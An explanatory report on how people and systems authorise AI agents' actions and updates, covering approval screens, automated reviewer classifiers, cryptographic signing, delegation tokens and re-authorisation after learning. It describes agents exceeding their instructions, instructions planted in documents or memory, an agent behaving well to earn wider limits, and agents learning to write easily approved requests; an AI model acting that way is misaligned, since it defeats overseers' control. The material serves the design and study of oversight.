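An approval can permit more than the person giving it expects. A practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to an entire workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permission allowed. Relying on an agent's plan carries a similar risk. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do, but a plan restricts later actions only if an enforcement point checks each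 action against it.

### Fewer and larger decisions

One proposed remedy is to let the agent finish a unit of work and then ask for approval of the whole batch. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes related actions easier to judge together. The accounts assistant could prepare a day's payments as drafts and send the director one list at four o'clock, where two payments to the same new supplier would appear next to each other.

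The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with larger proposals. But in Yan's study, people who saw ten requests were no better at blocking overreach than people who saw 18. Both numbers may be too small for fatigue to matter, so the study is weak evidence about a developer who faces hundreds. Reviewers can also easily miss one bad payment in a list of 60.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether approvers are still paying attention by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. A firm could run a small version of Anthropic's experiment on its own staff by adding a false invoice to the list once a month. This would measure people doing their real work, but it is also surveillance, and managers might use the scores to judge performance.

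### Consequences instead of commands

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better request leads to better decisions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
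| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen displays a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The statement links to the log entries that support it, and the person has to compare it with the restriction.

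Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but this gain may not be real, because the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the log and the consequence screen did equally badly, each with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

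Better screens take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests would take 55 minutes, so this remedy works only if people are asked less often. Violations were also far more common in the experiment than they would be in an office, where people might stop reading the consequence statement too after weeks of harmless requests.

The statement must also be correct. The software that generates it detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, and Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong. The same software can also block actions. For one agent, this cut the share of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, though it also prevented a few legitimate tasks. If a program can detect that an email breaks a restriction, there is little reason to ask a person who may approve it anyway. Hossain and colleagues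 would ask people only when the program lacks the evidence to decide.

### Sorting requests by reversibility

People could also concentrate on changes that nobody can undo. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and reverse them itself. The user needs to approve only sensitive access in advance, such as reading a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak.

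In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so they stayed in the separate layer for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

Reversibility is a better basis for sorting actions than a general sense of risk. Turan had three AI personas stand in for human reviewers, and they agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. But people can easily overestimate what they can reverse. Developers often rely on version control, which keeps earlier copies of a project's files. Zhong and colleagues point out that it omits files nobody has added to it and stores the copies in a folder the agent can delete. With the accounts assistant, the firm can discard a draft payment but may never recover one that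 has left the bank.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model that reads each request in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Actions that only read or search go ahead at once, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can check through version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that marks each action as allowed or blocked.

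The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the documents it has read. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier and keeps instructions planted in documents from reaching it. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reasons about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

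On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent, so its 89 per cent success in the later experiment did not come from blocking everything. It missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

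Some of those 52 cases were recorded because an employee refused the action, so people do sometimes stop an agent in their own work. Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The company's other comparisons are weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those using manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

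Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against its newest models running with the classifier. Only 0.09 per cent of attacks on its latest models succeeded without the classifier, so the result provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier works. In the same test, OpenAI's automated reviewer for its Codex agent had a clearer effect, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0 to 5.8 per cent.

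### Who approves changes to the reviewer

OpenAI had released a new version of that reviewer the week before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic warned in a footnote that this could change the results. Anthropic had also changed its own classifier, giving it more information about the projects it was protecting after the safety company Apollo Research found successful attacks. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

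Even a clear improvement to the reviewer can create a new gap, and customers who relied on the old version have no say in the change. Customers can define which services count as trusted and add their own rules, but the vendor controls the underlying model and the fixed instructions for recognising a user's agreement. An update to the model or those instructions can change which actions go ahead, even if the customer's settings stay the same.

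The reviewer cannot sensibly approve its own replacement, because a version that had become too lenient might find its own leniency acceptable. A person could approve the replacement, but she would be judging a model that makes thousands of decisions she will never see. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the leading AI developers, which increasingly use AI to oversee AI and whose staff may struggle to verify that the oversight works.

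Apollo's second test suggests a workable arrangement in which someone other than the vendor keeps a private set of dangerous and harmless cases and runs every new version on them before it takes over. The accounts firm could build such a set from its own past invoices, including the forgeries. The finance director would then decide whether the results were good enough, which she is equipped to do, and would need the right to keep the old reviewer if they were not.

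### Approving an adaptation

When the director approves a payment of €450, she knows the amount and the recipient, and the effect is complete within a day. If the assistant instead asks to save a note that one supplier's invoices need no matching order, she can read the note in five seconds, but its effect depends on invoices that nobody has sent yet. If it asks to install a new adapter, she cannot read the change because it is a file of numbers.

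The experiments by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues concerned approval of actions rather than of lasting changes to the agent itself, so their error rates do not directly apply to such changes. There is reason to expect people to do worse at approving these. Hossain and colleagues' screen can show a consequence because the steps behind it have already happened and a program can trace them. An adaptation's consequences lie in the future, so the screen would have to show a forecast.

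The effects of a change can also fall outside the approver's work. A colleague might approve a script because it reads one supplier's invoices correctly, without knowing which other invoices the assistant will use it on. The firm could limit where the assistant may use the script. An adapter is harder to limit in this way because, while loaded, it affects every request the assistant handles.

Reversibility can be a misleading test of which changes need approval here. The note is easy to delete, so a system that requires approval only for irreversible changes would let the assistant save it, even though the payments that follow from it may be irreversible. YoloFS could hold back the file containing the note, but the user would review it before its main effects had begun.

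The firm could show the director some of those effects by letting the assistant use the note or adapter for a week while it only drafts payments. She would see which drafts differ from what the old version would have paid, and could judge them as she judges any invoice. The comparison would cover only that week's invoices, so how much it shows about other invoices is a statistical question. If the adapter changes weekly, she would also have to spend time on this every week, and after a few months of harmless differences she might approve the list as automatically as Claude Code's users approve commands.

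AI systems can also learn from the approvals they receive. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people also approve out of habit or haste. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, the developer trains the agent on her approvals as signs of success, and the agent learns to write requests that are easy to approve without thinking. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. If the accounts assistant's weekly adapter learns from the requests that the director approved, the approvals she rushed through on Friday will help to shape the adapter she has to judge on Monday.

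## Cryptographic authorisation

Suppose the finance director reviews a week of draft payments and decides to let the accounts assistant install its new adapter. The installer, a program outside the model, then receives a file and a message stating that she approved it. Before loading the file, the installer must check that the message came from her, that it refers to this file and that it still applies. Cryptography lets the installer check all three by calculation, without having to trust the assistant, the network or whoever delivered the file.

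### Seven mechanisms

| Mechanism | Question it answers | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | Is this the same file, byte for byte? | A function turns a file of any size into a short number |
| Digital signature | Did someone with this key sign exactly this? | A private key produces the signature and a public key checks it |
| Expiry | Is the permission still in date? | The signed text includes an end time |
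| Single-use number | Has someone already used this permission? | The checker records each number and refuses it the second time |
| Multi-party signature | Did enough of the right people agree? | The rule demands, say, two signatures from three named people |
| Append-only log | Has anyone altered the record since? | Each entry includes a hash of the one before |
| Hardware attestation | What software did this machine load? | A chip hashes the software and signs the result with a built-in key |

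The common hash function SHA-256 turns any file into 256 bits. Changing one byte of the file flips about half of them, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A signature can therefore cover a very large file by covering its hash:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, H(m)), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(m), \sigma) \in \{\text{valid}, \text{invalid}\}$$

Here *m* is the message, *H* the hash function, *sk* the private key that the director keeps secret and *pk* the public key that anyone may know. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly produce a signature *σ* that passes verification. The installer still needs a way to confirm that *pk* belongs to the director. Anyone who can edit its list of trusted keys can add their own and approve whatever they like, so the list needs as much protection as the payment limits.

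In an append-only log, the hash stored with entry *eₙ* also covers the previous hash:

$$h_n = H(e_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

Altering a log entry changes its hash and every later hash. A firm that controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider, such as its auditor, needs to keep a recent hash for comparison.

Hardware attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded but does not show whether that software is any good. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine.

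### A signed approval for the weekly adapter

The director's approval could be a short file with seven fields, which she signs as a whole.

| Field | Example | What the installer checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the update | The hash of this week's adapter | The file it is about to load has the same hash |
| Version replaced | The hash of last week's adapter | That adapter is the one now running |
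| Scope | Supplier invoices, on a named base model | It is loading the adapter for that task and model |
| Test results | The hash of a report on 1,000 past invoices | The report matches and meets the firm's threshold |
| Approver | The finance director | Her public key fits the signature, and she may approve adapters |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | The time has not passed |
| Single-use number | A long random number | Nobody has used it before |

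If any check fails, the installer keeps the old adapter. If all pass, it marks the number as used and installs the new adapter in a single step. If these were separate steps, two installers running in parallel could both accept the same approval. The installer must also load the copy it hashed, because someone could swap the file on disk before a second read.

If one byte of the adapter changes after the director signs, the hashes no longer match and the installer rejects the file. This happens whether the change is a planted fault, a copying error or a harmless correction to a date, because a hash doesn't measure how much a change matters. Editing the approval itself, for example to move the expiry to the following Friday, invalidates the signature. The vendor therefore needs a new approval for even the smallest repair.

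The test-results field is weaker than it looks. It shows which report the director's approval refers to, but not that anyone ran the tests.

### Evidence from independent parties

One remedy is to have whoever can check a fact sign it. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, takes this idea from institutions such as medicine. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different authority, while nobody supervises her reasoning. Under his model, an AI agent plans freely but cannot carry out designated high-risk actions by itself:

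1. The agent declares the action it wants. A central hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects a signed statement from each independent service. Every statement includes the identifier and an expiry.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, makes sure no statement is missing, and applies a fixed rule to the facts.
4. If the rule allows the action, the hub performs it or issues a narrow permission, and logs the decision with its evidence.

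In the paper's software example, new code goes live only if the testing service reports that the tests passed and covered at least 80 per cent of the code, the review service reports two approvals and no unresolved comments, and the security scanner reports no serious flaws. The agent carries these statements to the hub but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the services' keys. For the weekly adapter, the vendor could sign a statement about the training data, an outside tester could sign the results and the director could sign her approval.

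The hub can verify who signed a fact but not whether it is true, and one false fact can disable several checks. In the paper's medical example, the service that looks for drug interactions also reports whether the drug is a controlled substance. If it is, the hub requires proof that the doctor may prescribe that class of drug. A mistaken "no" would make the hub skip this check, which depends on another service. The signers' independence also matters, because if the vendor also ran the testing service, both signatures would reflect the same party's judgment.

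Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that facts can change before a statement expires, and that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that each satisfy the rules. His model is a proof of concept. Collecting several signatures takes time, so it suits authorising one adapter a week better than authorising dozens of invoices a day.

### Delegation from a person to an agent

The director delegates routine payments to the assistant in advance. The bank needs to know that a request comes from the assistant, on her behalf and within her limits. OAuth, the protocol behind the "Allow" button, handles this poorly. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that one program connects directly to one service. If developers apply it to agents unchanged, the agent either reuses the person's token, so its requests look like hers, or holds a key with broad permissions,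 which stays the same indefinitely.

In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published an extension called token exchange, which distinguishes between the two. The assistant presents the director's token and its own to an authorisation server and receives a new one, which names her as the subject and the assistant as the actor. If the assistant passes work to a second agent, another exchange can add that agent to the record. But the standard requires services to ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain verify the path back to the person.

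Ordinary OAuth permissions are also coarse, often a single word such as "payments". Rich authorisation requests, an IETF standard from 2023, replace the word with structured details, so a token can permit one transfer of €450 to one account.

An agent that delegates further should be able to pass on less authority than it has, but never more. In 2014 Arnar Birgisson and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a token called a macaroon that enforces this arithmetically. The bank creates the token with a secret key *k*, and each new restriction *cᵢ* changes the token's authentication code:

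$$s_0 = \mathrm{MAC}(k, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{MAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is a hash that only someone with the right key can compute. Suppose the assistant's token permits payments of up to €500 to approved suppliers. The assistant can add "only supplier 17" and "before five o'clock" and hand the result to a helper agent, without contacting the bank. The helper can add more restrictions, but removing one would require the previous code, which it never received and can't work out from the current one. Restrictions on each token don't limit total spending, so ten helpers with €500 tokens could together spend €5,000 unless the bank also enforces the daily limit.

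*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller record of the relationship between person and agent, made of three tokens. An identity provider, such as the firm's login service, signs a token that identifies the director. A second token identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limits. The director signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the assistant may do. It also gives an expiry time or an address where services can check whether she has revoked it. A supplier's ordering system could then confirm that it was dealing with an AI agent, who the agent acted for and what the agent was allowed to order.

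Someone still has to write the limits. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce on its own, since "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places. They suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into exact rules about files, databases and other resources, which the user then reviews. In their example, a user allows an agent into the folders for one project but not into those with financial data. The model has to recognise every financial folder, whatever its name, and any mistake the user overlooks becomes binding when she signs the rules.

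### What an approval proves about the approver

A valid signature on the adapter's approval shows that someone, or some program, used the director's key. Establishing that she was present, saw the details of the update and understood them requires separate evidence for each.

The most widely used evidence of presence comes from WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. The private key stays inside an authenticator, such as a phone or a USB security key. The website sends a random challenge, and the authenticator signs a response tied to that challenge and to the site's address, so a thief can't replay it later or use it on another site. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a full recommendation since August, defines a test of user presence as a simple interaction, typically a touch, which anyone holding the authenticator can perform. User verification adds a PIN or a fingerprint and indicates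 that the same user has returned, but it treats colleagues who share a PIN as the same user.

A face scan does not necessarily show that a person made a decision. *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion piece by Gervais, the head of a technology firm, gives the example of a phone whose front camera captures a face during ordinary use. In that case, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires an explicit act, such as tapping a button. Even the tap shows only that the person meant to log in, not that she approved a particular transfer.

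European payment law ties a person's confirmation to the details of a specific payment. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that applies the full authentication procedure to an online payment must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The resulting code works only once, and changing the amount or payee invalidates it. The bank must also protect the displayed information against tampering.

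The rule is looser for batches, where the code only has to match the total and the list of payees. Read literally, this would let software move €300 from one supplier to another on the director's four o'clock list without invalidating her code. Banks may also skip the procedure for payees on a list the payer has already confirmed, and for corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure. Many of the assistant's payments could therefore go through without a new code. Gervais wants records to distinguish these payments from those a person has just confirmed. The EU is replacing the directive behind the rule, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* dates the final parliamentary vote to 14 December 2026 and the start of most new provisions to late 2028 or 2029.

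The theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows why the display matters. Moving the money required signatures from several people, and the legitimate signers provided them using hardware devices. But attackers had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed the transaction, so it showed a routine transfer when they were actually signing over control of the wallet. Every key worked as designed, and requiring more signatures would not have helped if all the signers had relied on the same page.

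Secure Payment Confirmation, a related W3C design that is still a draft, has the browser display the payment details and include them in what the person signs. iProov, a biometrics company, has proposed a similar design for AI agents called the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes how the software pauses an action, shows the person exactly what the agent would do, obtains proof of presence and approval, and verifies that proof before the action proceeds. iProov calls HAPS experimental and has published only part of a working implementation. HAPS doesn't prescribe how to prove presence, so the strength of an approval depends on the provider that vouches for it.

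Organisations don't need to wait for a standard to test whether the action a system takes matches the one approved on screen. Gervais recommends starting with a genuine approval and then changing the recipient, widening the permissions, substituting another file or using the approval twice. The system should refuse each of these attempts. Tsipursky, in another opinion piece, *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, describes a case without an attacker. Two minutes after an employee approves a purchase, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a new delivery address.

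A signature cannot show that the signer understood what they approved. W3C defines consent as including reading and understanding the prompt, yet its introduction describes a successful login as proof of the user's "presence and consent". That description is too strong by W3C's own definition, since a person can touch a key without reading anything. Even when people can see what they are approving, they may miss the danger, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was clearly visible. The director could read every field of her approval and still not know how the adapter will behave.

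### Signed models and software updates

Phones and computers have long checked the vendor's signature before installing an update, but signing AI models is newer. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Sigstore, a free signing service, can issue a certificate that lasts minutes and is tied to an email account or a build system, so the signer does not have to guard a key for years. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. A customer who checks the files against the signed list can tell whether anyone has changed the weights since the developer signed them.

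A signature check cannot detect a fault that was in the update before the developer signed it. In early 2020, attackers planted a back door in an update to a network-management product from the software company SolarWinds before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, which had a valid signature. A model trained on poisoned data would also pass the check, as would one with an honest mistake, such as an adapter that has learned from one customer to read the wrong figure on an invoice. In-toto, an open framework for software supply chains, requires a signed record of what was done at each stage of production. This makes a SolarWinds-style insertion harder to hide but does not show that an update is safe.

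Signatures help even less when the model runs on someone else's computers. The firm can hash an adapter it has on disk, but if a remote provider hosts the base model, the firm receives only text. The provider can sign a statement that a certain version produced the text, but the signature proves only that the provider made the statement. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave measurably different distributions of answers. The providers may have had ordinary reasons, such as compressing the model to save money, but a customer who had approved the original was using a different version.

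That test requires a reference copy, which customers of a closed model do not have. Hardware attestation could be used instead if the provider ran the model on an attested machine and published the expected hash. The customer would then have to trust the chip's maker and trust that nobody had tampered with the machine.

### Stolen keys

Someone who steals the director's private key can sign approvals that pass every check. In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at more than 20 organisations, including US government departments.

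Requiring several signatures makes theft less useful. If each of three keys has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief obtains at least two is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03 per cent. If all three people keep their keys on laptops run by the same IT department, the thefts are not independent and the true figure could be close to 1 per cent. The Update Framework, a 2010 design for distributing software, gives separate keys separate jobs and keeps the most powerful ones offline.

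Access tokens need different protection because agents use them constantly. A short expiry limits how long a thief can use one. Under DPoP, an IETF standard, the agent signs each request with its own private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. *AI Identity* describes another approach, in which a vault holds the real credentials and the agent receives only a reference to them. In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

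If the signing key is stolen, the firm can revoke it, but approvals dated before the theft are then in doubt because the thief can backdate forgeries. The installer should therefore accept an earlier approval only if it was in the log before the theft. Checking this requires someone outside the firm to hold a hash of the log from before the theft.

None of these measures stops a fraudster from using a forged invoice to trick the assistant into sending money, because the assistant signs the payment request with its own key.

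### Standards in late 2026

NIST's work on agents is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft plan released in February, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which are not binding. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and should leave a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet all the principles, and the project has not yet published its planned practical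 guide.

The IETF's specifications are further along, though some are still unfinished. Token exchange, rich authorisation requests and DPoP are published standards for software in general. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on a NIST post from August, lists rich authorisation requests and DPoP alongside newer designs such as Transaction Tokens, which carry the context of a request through a chain of services. In 2025 Transaction Tokens were still a working-group draft, which a group of engineers had agreed to develop but the IETF had not approved.

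Individual drafts, several of which concern AI agents, have even less standing. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) is a proposal in a research preprint, although its version number resembles a standard's. It would require each agent in a chain to pass on no more authority than it received, and every service to validate the whole chain.

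A firm that wanted to sign its adapter approvals today could use published standards for the hash, the signature and the token. It could also use rich authorisation requests to define a request type called "install adapter". But it would have to choose the fields itself, including the one that identifies the version being replaced, and write the installer that checks them.

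## Whether permission survives learning

A signed approval lets the installer load this week's adapter, but it does not settle whether the new version should keep the old one's permissions. The firm set the accounts assistant's limit of €500 per invoice after watching an earlier version pay bills correctly, and the assistant has since learned from months of corrections.

The case for reopening the limit is a short argument:

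1. The firm granted the authority on evidence about how the assistant behaves.
2. Learning turns the assistant into a different system.
3. Evidence about one system may not hold for another.
4. So after learning, the evidence may no longer support the grant.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call this the problem of authorisation continuity.

### The premises

Evidence about behaviour is seldom the only reason for granting permission. The firm might let an untested assistant pay bills of up to €20 because it can afford the mistakes. That reason holds however much the assistant learns, provided the assistant can't alter the payment service. Permission can also depend on circumstances. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluation assumed calm markets. When prices start to swing,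 the evaluation no longer supports the agent's freedom to trade, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Whether learning produces a different system depends on what counts as the system. Qin and colleagues compare the question to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. On the strictest view, changing one byte makes a new system. Zhang and Zhang's more practical test is whether the changed part can influence an action that the grant covers. For example, a note that a supplier's invoices need no matching order will affect payments, but a note naming the supplier's new contact won't.

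Evidence about an old version can also remain useful. A test showing that the payment service refuses a €501 payment holds for every version of the assistant, because it tests the payment service, but a test of how well the assistant reads handwriting may not hold after one update.

The argument therefore shows that authority should not pass to the changed system automatically. It doesn't show that the authority should lapse.

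### Competence and authority

Zhang and Zhang distinguish competence and authority from affordance, which is the set of actions the harness lets the model express. A model may know how bank transfers work but have no tool for making one. With the tool, it can request a transfer of €5,000, but the payment service will refuse the request.

Several security frameworks advise organisations to give an agent more freedom as its record improves, but an attacker may be able to fake a good record. Suppose the assistant's payment limit rises from €500 to €800 per invoice after three months without a mistake. An attacker who has planted instructions in its memory could make it behave perfectly for those three months to obtain the higher limit. The firm must therefore be able to bear fraudulent payments of €800 from the start.

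Zhang and Zhang conclude that an agent's own record may raise or lower its authority beneath a fixed ceiling but must never raise the ceiling itself. If raising an assistant's limit from €500 to €800 also required a check by an auditor whom the assistant can't influence, the firm could rely on the €500 limit until the auditor agreed.

### Layers that change at different speeds

An agent's parts change at different rates, so a single verdict on the whole agent can mislead. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, distinguishes five layers: pretraining, the later training that shapes conduct, the agent's written description of itself, its memory, and changes to its weights during use. Tallam scores how hard each layer is to govern:

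$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + 0.05}$$

*μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* is how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* is how easily people can reverse a change, and *o* is how easily they can observe one. Each is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on behaviour | Reversibility | Observability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
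| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights and adapters | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these numbers as illustrations, so the ranking is not a finding, but it shows why the layer that changes most often isn't necessarily the hardest to govern. Even if a text file changes often, anyone can compare two versions and restore the older one. Tallam recommends that reviews keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing. In the accounts assistant, that layer is the adapter, so checking the standing instructions daily would not be enough.

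A small experiment tested whether restoring the visible layer restores behaviour. Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that called for careful answers, then replaced it with one that called for brief, decisive ones. Under the new description, the model stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the careful description but left the memories in place. A second model scored the answers to five tasks, one of them about a suspicious payment, for how decisive they were. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was

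$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The memories recorded that users wanted speed, so they alone may explain a decisive answer. The experiment never had the model collect the same memories under the careful description, so it can't show whether the edited description had a lasting effect separate from that of the memories.

A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used 50 neutral questions and answers about software as the memories. The models' answers again stayed far from the originals after the restoration. Tallam acknowledges that adding any text to the prompt might have caused this, because no run combined the restored description with an empty memory. Still, both experiments suggest that reading an agent's instructions is a poor way to confirm that it behaves like the approved system.

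### Changes that reopen a grant

Tallam would have organisations authorise what an agent may become as well as what it may do. Zhang and Zhang offer a rule for this. The user who makes a grant fixes two things in advance: a ceiling *B*, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under the grant, and a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change the grant can survive. If the system proposes a set of permissions at time *t*, a monitor outside the agent removes whatever exceeds the ceiling:

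$$P_t = P_t^{\text{proposed}} \cap B$$

The monitor then allows an action only if all its effects lie within *P_t* and every change since the grant is of a listed kind. An unlisted change suspends the grant even if the next payment is for €5.

Permissions can shrink at any time, which is useful because learning sometimes reduces the access a task requires. If the assistant learns to check tax numbers against its own records, it no longer needs access to an outside lookup service.

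Zhang and Zhang identify six kinds of change that should prompt a review of a grant. The examples here apply them to the accounts assistant.

| Kind of change | Example | Why the grant may be out of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control state | A new adapter or standing instruction | The assistant may choose different actions |
| Capability | A new tool, or new code behind an old one | The same request may have other effects |
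| Delegation | A helper agent takes over supplier emails | Nobody assessed the helper |
| Task phase | The assistant moves from drafting payments to sending them | Mistakes become hard to reverse |
| Trust context | Text from an invoice becomes a lasting note | An outsider may be steering the assistant |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off the payment service's log | A safeguard behind the grant has weakened |

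The categories overlap, and a change in one of them doesn't automatically cancel the grant. The firm could continue the grant, narrow it, suspend it or ask the director. Zhang and Zhang are strictest about changes in enforcement and would block actions until someone with authority over the safeguards has dealt with the change.

### Tying authority to an exact version

The simplest envelope allows no changes. The firm hashes the assistant's weights, adapter, notes, scripts and instructions together and attaches the payment permission to that hash. Any change suspends the permission until the director grants it again. The evidence therefore always describes the system that holds the permission, and nobody has to judge which changes matter.

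Zhang and Zhang object that this method rejects many harmless changes. If the assistant saved ten notes a day, the firm would need ten new grants a day. The firm could leave the notes out of the hash and make one grant a week for the adapter, but then the note about matching orders would not require a new grant.

Qin and colleagues also point out that a hash of the weights is out of date after the first update. A defender of hashing could reply that the firm wants the mismatch as a warning. The objection is stronger if the firm wants to say that the same assistant has worked for it all year, because a hash identifies only one version.

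A hash covers only the data it is computed from, so it doesn't change when the assistant moves from drafting payments to sending them, or when a remote service behind one of its tools starts to behave differently.

### The governable individual

Qin and colleagues attach identity to a contract. They designed the "governable individual" for robots that learn on the job, though most of it would fit the accounts assistant. The contract sets out:

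- the agent's purpose and the things it must never do
- the most authority it may have
- its list of capabilities
- the format of its memory
- the bodies it may occupy, if it is a robot
- who may update it, and how the operator audits it

A hash of the contract serves as the agent's public identity. It contains nothing about the weights, so learning leaves it unchanged.

Each skill the agent acquires must declare the kinds of effect it needs. If they fit the contract, the system admits the skill and records it in a signed log. If the skill needs a new kind of effect, the system refuses it until the operator signs a MODIFY transaction, which changes the contract and therefore the hash. A new body or model supplier also requires this signature. The effect gate still checks each action at run time, whatever the skill declared.

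This is identity in roughly the sense that a company stays the same company when all its staff change. An outsider can use it to find out which rules bound the agent when it acted and who was responsible for them, which matters after an accident. It doesn't show that the agent still behaves as it did when the operator signed. A supplier's switch to a nearly identical model would require a new signature, but years of gradual learning could replace all the agent's habits without one.

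The operator can also draw the boundary in the wrong place. Qin and colleagues note that a contract that is too tight prevents useful work, and one that is too loose leaves little for a signature to control.

### Authority that follows the evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, or ACCA, sets a ceiling too, but the agent seldom has a right to all of it. The system works out how much authority the current evidence supports:

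1. It selects the evidence that is both valid and applicable.
2. It works out which claims that evidence supports, such as "this agent executes orders reliably".
3. It applies the principal's policy to turn those claims into permissions, and keeps the result within the ceiling.

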